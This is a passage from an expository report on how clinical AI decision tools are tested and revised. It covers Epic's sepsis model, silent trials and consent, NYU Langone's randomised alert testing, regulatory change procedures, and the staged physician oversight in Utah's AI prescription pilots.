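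If the display and the ward routine are part of the treatment, a good result at one hospital may not carry over to the next, which increases the demand for evidence. This also strengthens the designers' case, because a team that has never tried the display and routine on a ward enters its large trial with a half-developed treatment. Only five of the 64 trials reported whether the tool suited the work of the clinic. When a trial failed, readers often could not tell whether the model was poor or the staff could not use it.

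Drug developers start with small, supervised studies, partly to find the right dose. The comparison with drugs therefore supports small, supervised live studies of decision tools while their makers can still adjust them.

### Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case of a tool that spread before outsiders had properly tested it. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what had happened to patients during 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

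Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent), although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. For every 1,000 stays, the model flagged about 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not. It missed the other 44 with sepsis.

Staff had also noticed many of the flagged cases themselves. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. These patients were the most likely to benefit from an alert, and staff would have had to investigate about 38 alerts to find one of them.

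University of Michigan researchers measured the Epic Sepsis Model's discrimination at 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model's correct predictions could include cases that doctors had already spotted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

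The Michigan study measured predictions and did not look for harm, so it is not evidence that the model caused deaths. It does show that hospitals were relying on a tool without knowing how well it performed. Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of the first version, from slightly worse than a coin toss to as good as Epic had claimed. A hospital could not have known how well the model worked there without checking.

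The second version, from 2022, is a different model that learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). When Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions at four health systems, the new one was better at all of them. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 of every 100 flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 for the old version. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have missed many cases or given its staff too many alerts. False alarms remain common, and staff who want to catch sepsis that will begin within 12 hours have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

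The 2026 study also shows why it is better to test a tool before adopting it. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts and could not switch them off. The live alerts could influence the data used to judge the model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the model can look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small, but they could not rule it out.

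Health care organisations are also slow to stop using bad tools. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 were still using the first version of the tool.

The case strongly supports requiring evidence before use, but it gives weaker support to the constraints that designers complain about. Hospitals installed the model as ordinary software rather than as a research project, so research ethics rules did not apply. The company had to satisfy its customers, but its finished product did not need the ethics committee approval that a designer needed for a paper mock-up. Singh concluded that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight, and that hospitals need more open models that outsiders can check and staff can turn off.

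### Consent and hidden outputs

Testing a tool properly creates its own ethical problem, because at some stage the team will withhold the tool's predictions. For example, the kidney tool might be running silently when it gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of kidney failure. Nobody tells the doctor, and the patient's kidneys fail the next day.

The usual defence of withholding a prediction is that the patient received the same care as if the tool had not existed, and that nobody yet knew whether the prediction was reliable. For example, of every 100 patients that Epic's first sepsis model flagged at Michigan, about 88 did not have sepsis. Passing on all those warnings could have led doctors to give many patients unnecessary antibiotics.

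But this defence weakens as the results come in. If nine out of ten of the kidney tool's warnings have proved right after two months, the team can no longer claim not to know whether the next one is likely to be right. It should therefore decide in advance who may see the hidden outputs, what result would end the silent period, and what team members must do if they notice that a patient is in danger. Nichol and colleagues' experts discussed a similar question about children whose eye scans show signs of disease. One thought it debatable whether researchers may "just sit back and watch" how many of the children see a specialist, or must make the appointments themselves.

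Ethicists normally justify withholding an AI tool's output from some patients in a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning that the medical community is genuinely uncertain which group will do better. Papareddy and colleagues think silent AI weakens this justification, since one group's doctors may be missing a warning they could have acted on, and the patients may never learn that it existed. The justification is weakest when silent tests have gone well. However, the trials that van de Sande and colleagues reviewed suggest that a model's accuracy does not by itself settle which group will do better.

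Chislett and colleagues examine a harder case, in which a hospital already believes that a model works but needs to update it. When doctors treat a patient because of a high score and the treatment succeeds, the records show a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model trained on those records will rate similar patients as low-risk. One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores the hospital withholds so that it has data unaffected by the scores for training the next version. Equipoise cannot justify withholding them, because patients in the hold-out set lose a benefit if the scores help, and the hospital has no reason to use the model if they don't.

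Chislett and colleagues think withholding a model's scores for research is sometimes tolerable. One example is a Scottish model that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year. A missing score would rarely do immediate harm, and a better model would benefit everyone. But they think withholding the Epic sepsis model's score would be "a gross violation" of research ethics, because sepsis can kill quickly and the patients are too ill to give proper consent.

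That verdict depends on the score helping patients. The Michigan results made this doubtful for the first version, and the 2026 study of the second version did not measure the effect on deaths. If hospitals may not withhold a score that might save lives, nobody can run the randomised trial that would show whether it does. The protective view therefore has to allow hospitals to withhold a score while there is real doubt about its benefit, or it will end up protecting untested tools.

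If researchers ask every patient for permission, their model or trial relies on volunteers, who differ from other patients, so its results may be misleading for everyone else. In a cluster-randomised trial, a patient may also arrive on a ward that the researchers assigned weeks earlier, before anyone could ask for consent. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* defines a research subject as someone whose interests a study's interventions may compromise, including anyone on whom the researchers intervene directly. In a trial of a decision tool, this can include the clinicians, who then also have a claim to be asked.

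Lighter forms of consent offer a compromise. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* (2025) reviews studies of what people find acceptable in trials within routine care. Patients and ethics committees tend to accept a simplified procedure when the risk is low and there is a clear way to opt out. They are less comfortable with only notifying patients, especially when the trial affects a person's own treatment. Many AI trials might qualify for simplified consent. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) examined 114 trials whose consent documents were available and rated 62 as low risk, 49 as medium and three as high. American review boards typically use a faster form of review for silent studies, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), but they must also determine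 whether the tool counts as a medical device.

Outside research, patients often have no say in whether a clinical AI tool is used in their care. In the United Kingdom, as Chislett and colleagues note, a doctor does not need a patient's consent to use a prediction model. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use such a system, and that the case for a legal duty in some situations is stronger than the legal scholar Glenn Cohen has allowed. A hospital may need no permission to turn on a tool for every patient, but it has to justify itself to a committee if it turns the tool on for only half of them to find out whether it works. This should trouble people who hold the protective view as much as it troubles the designers.

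### The harm of waiting

Waiting for proof can also harm patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a figure that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4 per cent rise in deaths. Papareddy and colleagues describe a review of many studies, which found that automated warning systems reduced deaths in hospital. If a new tool works as well as these, some patients it could have saved will die while its makers collect evidence. Designers add that if nobody may try a tool early, its faults will still be there when it reaches patients.

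Defenders of caution have a fairly good answer to the point about delay, which is that nobody knows in advance which tools will save lives. The trial record gives no reason to assume that a promising one will, and Papareddy and colleagues themselves describe the evidence that sepsis models improve outcomes as limited. The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, one of the most impressive systems, was associated with faster treatment when staff confirmed its alerts promptly, but the study had no comparison group of patients treated without it. Adopting a tool too early is also hard to undo. Hospitals that adopted the first Epic model came to depend on it, while a hospital that waits can still adopt a tool next year. None of this helps the patients who die during the wait, so it justifies only as much delay as it takes to get useful evidence.

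The designers' point about faulty tools is harder to answer. If a fault appears only in live use, some patients will have to be the first exposed to it, and it is better for that to happen in a small study supervised by a senior doctor than after 700 hospitals have installed the tool. An ethicist can insist on that supervision, on earlier tests and on a plan for stopping, but none of these conditions is a reason to refuse an early trial.

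Recent statements from medicine are mostly about finished products that arrive without evidence. In October 2025, the medical journal *JAMA* published Angus, Khera and colleagues' *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (2025), the report of a meeting on AI it had held a year earlier. According to Medical Economics' *Medicine is flying blind on AI* (2025), the report warns that AI has already entered nearly every layer of health care while evidence of its real-world value remains scarce. JAMA Network, the journal's publisher, summarises the report as recommending that researchers define the intervention and the setting, identify how the tool is meant to produce its effect, and record the outcomes. Researchers could hardly identify how a tool is meant to produce its effect without studying how clinicians use it.

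*Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concern from interviews with 17 experts in Germany, among them doctors, developers, a patient representative and a member of an ethics committee. Companies might put a tool into clinical use before they have finished developing it, for instance in the hope of quick profits. Under a strict reading of the rule, a company that sells an unfinished tool and a research team that tries one on a single ward are both using it on patients too early, but only the research team is looking for faults.

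McCradden would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools, Adelaide University reports. This requirement would apply to hospitals that buy software as well as researchers who study it. A silent trial of a few months at Michigan would probably have revealed the first Epic model's flaws before anyone received its alerts, but it could not have shown whether nurses had time to respond to them.

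## Why some hospitals test and revise tools during routine care

Hospitals change their software all the time, usually without a study. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues report in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* that NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, went from 13 alerts in its electronic health record to 117 in five years. Hospitals commonly switch on one version of a new alert for everyone without testing whether it helps.

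People who hold the third view of the four constraints see this as a missed opportunity. A hospital that already plans to change an alert could show the new version for a random half of its patients and compare the results using records it already keeps. It could then adopt the better version and test another against it. On this view, evaluations are slow mostly because researchers run them as separate projects, each with its own staff, data and permissions. A hospital that tests tools during routine care already has the staff and data, and needs fewer permissions.

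### Rapid randomised testing

NYU Langone now tests and revises its tools during routine care. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes a programme that began there in January 2018 with money from a hospital trustee. At the time, the hospital was showing doctors millions of alerts a year, posting thousands of reminder letters and making about 19,000 phone calls to patients who had gone home. It did not really know whether any of this worked. Within a year, the programme completed ten randomised projects. Its core team of five cost less than $350,000 a year.

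Technology companies call the method A/B testing, because they show version A of a web page to some users and version B to others. For a hospital alert, the steps that Austrian and colleagues describe are roughly these:

1. Staff spend about a week watching and interviewing clinicians who use the current alert.
2. The team sketches alternatives on paper, shows them to clinicians and managers, and builds the most promising ones in a test copy of the record system.
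3. Before switching anything on, the team chooses its measures of success and some safety measures that would reveal harm.
4. The record system shows different versions for randomly chosen patients or clinics, typically for four to six weeks.
5. The team compares the results and decides whether to adopt a version, test another or stop.

Each version of the alert stays fixed while the hospital tests it, and the team revises it between rounds. Each result therefore applies to a version the hospital can adopt, and the next round can start from that version.

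Rounds this short work only for some projects, so Horwitz and colleagues look for frequent events and outcomes that soon appear in records staff already keep. In one project, callers invited patients to book an annual check-up. Each six-week round compared the best script so far with a new one, using 300 to 400 patients, and every round brought some improvement. A forecast of one-year survival with a heart pump would not qualify, but the hypothetical kidney tool might, because kidney failure soon shows up in routine blood tests.

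The programme also avoids giving staff extra work. In a project on phone calls to discharged patients, the callers worked from a live list that the software could not randomise, so the team filtered out everyone with an even medical-record number. The two groups were similar in size and make-up, although this is not true randomisation. The calls made no difference to how many of the 3,267 patients needed hospital care again within 30 days. Reminder letters about overdue preventive care also had no effect, and dropping them would save $25,000 a year.

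### What the alert trials changed

One of the first projects concerned an alert that reminded nurses to order flu vaccine for patients on the wards. It appeared about 23 times per patient per day, and nurses accepted it about 2 per cent of the time. Many nurses believed that they could not order the vaccine without a doctor's signature, so the team reworded the alert to say that they could. In a five-week randomised trial, the new wording made almost no difference.

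A design fault blurred the trial's comparison of the two versions. The record system could assign versions to patients but not to nurses, and nearly every nurse looked after patients from both groups and so saw both versions.

After the disappointing result, the team looked more closely at the alert and found that nurses who dismissed it did not realise it would return the next time they filed their notes. The team removed the dismiss button, so that nurses had to either order the vaccine or give a reason not to, and the alert then appeared about 8 times per patient per day. Later the team found that nurses were dismissing it most often in units such as the recovery room, where nursing managers agreed it did not belong. The team removed it from those units and let nurses elsewhere silence it temporarily, which reduced the alerts to about 7 per patient per day.

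The team did not randomise these later changes because it thought they were almost certain to help and did not want half the nurses to wait. The largest improvement in the project therefore came from studying how nurses worked, as designers recommend, rather than from a randomised test. About 91 per cent of patients met the vaccination standard at discharge during the trial, compared with 88 and 89 per cent under the later versions. Because the later versions had no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the quieter alert caused some nurses to miss patients or whether something else differed between those months.

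A second alert prompted doctors in outpatient clinics to help patients stop smoking. The team wrote three versions: one cited the fee a doctor could charge for counselling, one cited evidence about good care, and one cited the hospital's policy. This time the team randomised whole clinics to avoid the problem with the nurses. It ran three rounds of four to five weeks over eight months, adding and removing pictures during that time.

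Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that the version about fees had worked best, and they projected 1,842 extra prescriptions a year if every clinic used it. In 2021, Austrian and colleagues published a fuller analysis that found no significant difference between the versions. In the first round, doctors had responded to the fee version 27 per cent of the time, compared with 21 and 25 per cent for the other two. But doctors at the clinics assigned to the fee version had already responded to the old alert 26 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in the other groups. The team had not checked for this difference before starting the test. The earlier paper counted prescriptions and the later one counted any helpful response, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, a hospital that adopted the fee version because of the first result would have been relying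 largely on a difference between clinics.

The first round displayed the alert nearly 27,000 times, but the corrected estimate was still imprecise. It was compatible with the fee version having anywhere from about half the policy version's odds of a response to odds two-thirds higher. Doctors in one clinic tend to behave alike, so precision depends more on the number of clinics than on the number of alerts. The hospital also merged and removed some clinics during the trials, which disrupted the original randomisation.

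This uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Creating a Learning Health System Through Randomization* (2020), a summary of a talk by Horwitz, notes that statistical significance is not always the right standard for a health system. If two phone scripts cost the same and neither can hurt anyone, a manager loses nothing by choosing the one that is probably better. A manager choosing a threshold for sepsis alerts needs much stronger evidence, because a wrong choice could delay treatment.

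### From alerts to AI

The NYU programme has continued, and NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* lists a 2023 trial of decision support for heart failure and a 2025 project on text messages about children's vaccinations. NYU Langone has also begun to test language models as quality improvement. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* describes a study in which junior doctors, under time pressure, edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by a model and others written by physicians. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions in pairs. The hospital ran the study to prepare for a pilot of the software.

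At the University of California, San Diego, a language model checked whether emergency doctors had followed the national quality standard for treating severe sepsis. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a cluster-randomised trial with all 66 senior physicians who regularly worked in two emergency departments. Some received feedback from the model when a patient was discharged, and the others worked as usual. The trial took less than seven months, from December 2024 to July 2025.

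One of these systems drafts a document that a doctor edits, and the other comments on care that is already over, so neither advises a clinician about a patient whose treatment is still undecided. Because their mistakes are less likely to hurt someone than a bad sepsis warning, they are easier to test quickly. AI Consult in Kenya fits the third view more closely, because Penda Health revised a tool that clinicians were using during visits and then tested it in its own clinics.

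### Quality improvement or research

In the United States, federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve its own service is not doing research in this sense, even if it uses some of the same methods. NYU Langone's ethics committee considered the programme before it began and decided that the projects were quality improvement, for several reasons:

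- People involved in the patients' care run the projects in order to improve care at their own hospital.
- The hospital promptly puts good results into practice.
- The risk to patients is minimal.
- The lessons probably depend on local habits and may not apply elsewhere.
- The projects aim to get recommended care to more patients.

The committee did not think randomisation alone turned a project into research, and Horwitz and colleagues report that committees at other institutions have agreed.

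This decision removes much of the delay. According to Austrian and colleagues, teams can typically certify their own projects as quality improvement, so a new version of an alert does not need another review. In 2009, Coyle and Doherty called repeated evaluation generally impossible because of the need for a new review. NYU Langone also does not let patients or clinicians opt out. Horwitz and colleagues consider an opt-out unworkable for changes to a whole system and not ethically necessary for quality improvement.

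These hospitals try to avoid taking anything away from patients. When they compare an existing service with no service, they prefer one that already can't reach everyone who qualifies. For instance, community health workers in the emergency department were reaching only 7 per cent of the patients who qualified. Choosing those patients at random didn't change how many were reached, and it may have been fairer than choosing whoever was convenient.

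One objection is that a team can escape scrutiny by labeling its project "quality improvement". The classification depends largely on the team's stated intent, and a team that wants to start next week has a reason to choose that label. The label can also describe the work poorly. NYU Langone registers its projects publicly and publishes results in international journals, which is good scientific practice but weakens the claim that the lessons are mainly local. Patients who would have objected to a project may also never learn that it took place.

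Supporters can reply that most hospitals would otherwise make the same change for everyone without measuring its effect. That argument is convincing for the wording of a flu alert, but much less so for a new predictive model. Treating such a model as ordinary software can cause problems, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model.

Horwitz and colleagues accept that a project to find out whether a clinical intervention is effective or safe should be a clinical trial. Under this rule, a hospital could use quality improvement to compare two screen positions for a kidney alert that it already had good reason to use, but not to find out whether doctors should stop a patient's drugs on the tool's advice. Designers mostly want to test the display, and ethicists mostly worry about the advice, so the distinction would resolve much of their disagreement. But a new tool usually brings a new display and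 new advice together, and where teams certify their own projects as quality improvement, the team that wants to proceed also decides whether it needs a trial. An independent check of any project that gives clinicians new medical advice would take little time and remove most of this worry.

### A checklist revised during real emergencies

Outsiders can also revise a tool in live use, as happened with the digital trauma checklist that Kulp and Sarcevic described in 2018. Designers from Drexel University developed it with doctors at Children's National Hospital in Washington, for the leaders of teams that treat badly injured children. It runs on a tablet and lists the checks and treatments a team should complete in the first minutes. The designers changed it many times in response to what happened in real resuscitations. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* describes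 a more cautious approach, in which a Dutch team carried out all three rounds of revision in simulations.

The Drexel team later compared 47 resuscitations in which the leader used a paper checklist with 47 in which the leader used the tablet. With the tablet, teams completed the first airway check more often but examined the ears and lower legs less often. Leaders filled in more of the checklist, but teams worked no faster. The overall change was small, with no clear sign of harm, though 47 cases are too few to rule out rare harms.

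The checklist project shows that a team can revise its design and test it again, but it does less to answer the complaint about time, since the work went on for nearly a decade. Mistakes in a checklist are also easier to spot than mistakes in a predictive model. Everyone in the room already accepts that a team should check the airway, and an experienced leader can see at once if an item is missing or in the wrong place. Clinicians can't tell whether a prediction of kidney failure is wrong until the blood tests come back, so a team that revises a model during real care needs stronger protection against its own mistakes.

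### Changing a tool during a study

When a project does count as research, the team usually needs permission to change the tool partway through. The rules vary by country, but regulators generally distinguish small changes from those that could affect patient safety or the reliability of the results.

In the United States, researchers may not change an approved study until the ethics committee agrees, unless they need to remove an immediate danger to participants. One experienced member of the committee can approve a minor change, but the full committee must review a larger one. Federal rules set no deadline, so the wait depends on the committee. If the tool is an experimental medical device that poses a significant risk, the Food and Drug Administration must also approve important changes, and it has 30 days to respond. The company can make smaller improvements in response to what it learns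 during the study if it notifies the agency within five working days.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires the sponsor of a device study to notify national authorities of any substantial change and wait at least 38 days before making it. In the United Kingdom, ethics committees have usually had up to 35 days to give an opinion on a substantial change, while minor changes do not need an opinion. These periods do not include time spent preparing the paperwork.

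For the kidney tool, correcting a confusing label would probably be a minor change, while lowering the threshold so that the tool flags twice as many patients would probably be a substantial one. A five-week wait is tolerable in a year-long trial, but it is as long as an entire round of testing at NYU Langone and too long for a team that hoped to fix something every week.

*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers can retrain a model during a trial, for example to correct a bias, but that the update may then reach patients before anyone has validated it. A team can reduce this risk by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing clinicians the new version's output.

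### What the average result means

Permission to revise a tool during a trial does not solve the statistical problem. Suppose a randomised trial of the kidney tool lasts a year and includes 4,000 patients, half of whom are treated using the tool. For the first six months, the alert appears during the drug round and has no effect. The team then moves the alert, and it begins to work.

| Period | Kidney failure without the tool | Kidney failure with the tool | Difference |
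|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | None |
| Second six months | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 4 percentage points |
| Whole year | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 2 percentage points |

The average benefit is 2 percentage points. This is a valid measure of how much patients gained that year from a tool that the team was still improving, but neither version of the tool had that effect. A hospital that adopts the tool now will get the later version, and can hope for a benefit nearer 4 points. The average also depends on when the team moved the alert. It would have been 3 points if the team had moved it after three months, and 1 point if they had moved it after nine.

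The team can analyse the second six months separately because the trial still assigned the tool to patients at random. But this analysis would include only half the patients, so the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would widen to about 1.6 to 6.4 points. It would be wider still if the trial had randomised doctors instead of patients.

It would be a mistake to compare the 60 cases with the 100 cases among patients with the tool in the first half of the year. Suppose the hospital had also stopped using a drug that damages kidneys, and cases in the group without the tool had fallen from 100 to 80. The tool would then account for only 20 of the 40 fewer cases, and the hospital could not know this without the comparison group.

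Even a proper comparison within the second half does not prove that moving the alert caused any change in results, since by then doctors had also had six months to get used to the tool. To test the effect of the move, the team would have to randomise between the old and new positions, as NYU Langone did with its wordings. If an update made the tool dangerous, averaging in good results from the first half could hide the harm. The people who monitor safety therefore need separate results for each version.

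### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of AI tools can shorten the wait by getting a set of changes approved before making them. The Food and Drug Administration allows makers of AI devices to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the agency authorises the plan together with the device, the company can later make those changes without a new application. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the maker specified it at the first assessment.

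In a plan for the kidney tool, the company might commit to retraining the model every three months on data from recent patients. It would replace the old version only if the new one did at least as well on patients whose data were not used in training, including older patients and those with diabetes.

These plans are for products on the market, but a research team could put something similar in its protocol. An ethics committee could approve a range of positions for the alert, a range of thresholds and a test that each new version must pass. It would then need to review the study again only if the team wanted to go outside those limits. But a plan covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. A team can predict that it will need to adjust a threshold, but it would have been harder to predict that many teenagers in therapy would struggle to type their answers into a detective game.

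### Tools that keep changing

Some researchers want to go further and treat change as a normal part of using a tool. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, point out that developers usually train a model, freeze it and install it, and that hospitals rarely update it afterwards. They think this suits language models badly, because developers can retrain these models on users' reactions, and a model's behaviour also changes with its instructions and how clinicians phrase their questions.

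A proposed alternative is "dynamic deployment", in which the tool keeps learning while clinicians use it and the hospital continuously measures how well it works. The hospital might track readmissions, the time doctors spend on each note, or experts' reviews of the output. Based on the results, it could retrain the model, rewrite the model's instructions, change the interface or train the staff.

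Rosenthal and colleagues judge all of these together, as McCradden and colleagues do with their "intervention ensemble". Fosset and colleagues give an example that shows why this makes sense. An AI tool for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. Improving the lighting there might have helped patients more than improving the model.

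To show that regulators could accept this, Rosenthal and colleagues point to adaptive trials, which researchers have used for more than 30 years. In some early drug trials, researchers update a statistical model with each patient's result and use it to choose the next patient's treatment. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because dynamic deployment changes the treatment itself, while these trials change only the rule for assigning patients. An update that helps most patients could make the tool worse for a few.

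Dynamic deployment can take place inside a randomised trial, with one group of patients receiving care from the changing system and another receiving usual care. As in the kidney example, the average then measures how well the whole process of using and improving the tool has worked so far. Rosenthal and colleagues also allow for deployments without a comparison group. Without one, a hospital could see readmissions falling but could not tell whether the tool was responsible. Fosset and colleagues give monitoring the more modest role of signalling when a tool needs a new formal evaluation.

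Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would have to pay for the measurement systems, and that the outcomes most important to patients are the hardest to collect. They also note that many leading language models belong to companies that do not let hospitals retrain them, and warn that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act without a human. Using a continuously learning tool outside a trial again raises Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues' question of whether every patient treated with it is a research subject, and calling the arrangement quality improvement would not answer that question.

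### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that keeps the tool's task narrow and loosens supervision in stages. The pilot takes place on patients' phones, not in a hospital. An app from Nolla Health asks adults about their acne, scans their faces from five angles and can issue a first prescription without a visit to a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away or refer some patients, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

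Utah can temporarily relax a state rule for one company and one product, under an agreement that sets conditions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages as the company describes them:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' checks | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
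| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None given |

The company can move up a stage only with 95 per cent agreement between the tool and the physicians, no serious patient harm, and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a severe adverse event or a critical system failure returns the tool to full physician review. Outside auditors also examine the tool's decisions.

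The pilot shows that a regulator can let a tool reach patients early and still keep control of it, but its tests are weaker than they may look. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose risks doctors know well, but it would not be for sepsis. The target for agreement with physicians is also easy to meet. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the tool's recommendations before the pilot. Even high agreement does not show that patients' skin improves, which would require a comparison with patients who saw a doctor.

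Critics had already objected to an earlier pilot in Utah, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state now presents proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them.

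It has also tightened the rules for Doctronic. Originally, physicians could stop checking each renewal in advance once the system had handled 250 prescriptions in total. Now the system must handle 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before the checks on that group are relaxed. Under the old rule, many successful renewals of one common medicine could have led to looser checks on another that the system had hardly ever handled.

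If the app in the acne pilot is a medical device, it may have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration before its first patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

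## How much can be learned before a tool affects care

NYU Langone tests alerts on real patients while it can still change the alerts, and Utah now allows something similar for acne prescriptions. Most teams don't get such permission early on, so they rely on tests that cannot affect anyone's care. The ban on unfinished designs does little harm unless those tests miss important faults that live use would expose, in which case the designers' complaint is justified.

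### Written cases

A vignette study is the easiest of these tests to arrange because it needs only written cases and an hour of clinicians' time. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports one such trial from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was one of the strongest language models. Researchers gave 92 physicians five cases drawn from real patients, with identifying details removed, and randomly assigned half of the physicians to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Physicians received the information in stages, as they would in a hospital, and most questions were about what to do for the patient rather than the diagnosis.

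Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43 out of 100 on average, and those without it scored 36. GPT-4 on its own scored 44, so the physicians may have added little to its answers, though that comparison was imprecise. Graders gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones, which favours people who write more. Adjusting for answer length reduced the advantage of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Graders thought that just under 8 per cent of answers in each group could cause severe harm.

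Ahn's *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* describes a South Korean trial that divided doctors with recent emergency experience into three groups, one of which saw the AI's suggestions with the reasons for them. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, the model it used, but researchers still use the method. Written cases make such comparisons cheap, so a team can try several ways of presenting advice before choosing one for the ward.

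Written cases also let a team give doctors wrong advice on purpose and count how many follow it, which nobody could do with real patients. For the kidney tool, the team could include two cases in which the software recommends stopping a drug that the patient badly needs. If half the doctors agree, the team has found a serious danger without hurting anyone.

In studies that use written cases, researchers decide when the doctor uses the tool, a weakness that designers see in other laboratory studies. The researchers have also collected the relevant facts for her. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who had the model spent about two minutes longer on each case, which did no harm because they had set the time aside. At that rate, an emergency doctor who sees 20 patients in a shift would need about 40 more minutes.

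### Whether doctors follow the advice

Many laboratory studies judge a tool by how often clinicians accept its suggestions. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this is often the wrong measure. Doctors may use part of a suggestion and ignore the rest. They may reject a wrong diagnosis but order a useful test because of it. A doctor may also agree completely with advice that had no effect on her decision because it arrived after she had entered her order.

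In a study of mouth cancer, *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare two screen designs for an AI tool that classifies mouth sores. Ten dental specialists looked at photographs that pathologists had already classified, and had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. One design showed all the AI's information at once, and the other revealed it step by step to make the specialists think harder and depend on the AI less.

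The step-by-step design seems to have had the opposite effect. The specialists' average rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. One said the slower version seemed to have "a machine that thinks". With ten people, a difference this small could easily be chance.

The interviews were more informative than the scores. One senior clinician, who would normally see the patient and want to know about braces, smoking and age, said, "We don't actually work this way." Others said they would consult an AI only about difficult cases, whereas the study had shown them one photograph after another. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an uninterrupted series of tasks may encourage people to rely on the AI. If so, laboratory studies could overstate both the risk that doctors will trust a tool too much and the chance that they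 will use it at all.

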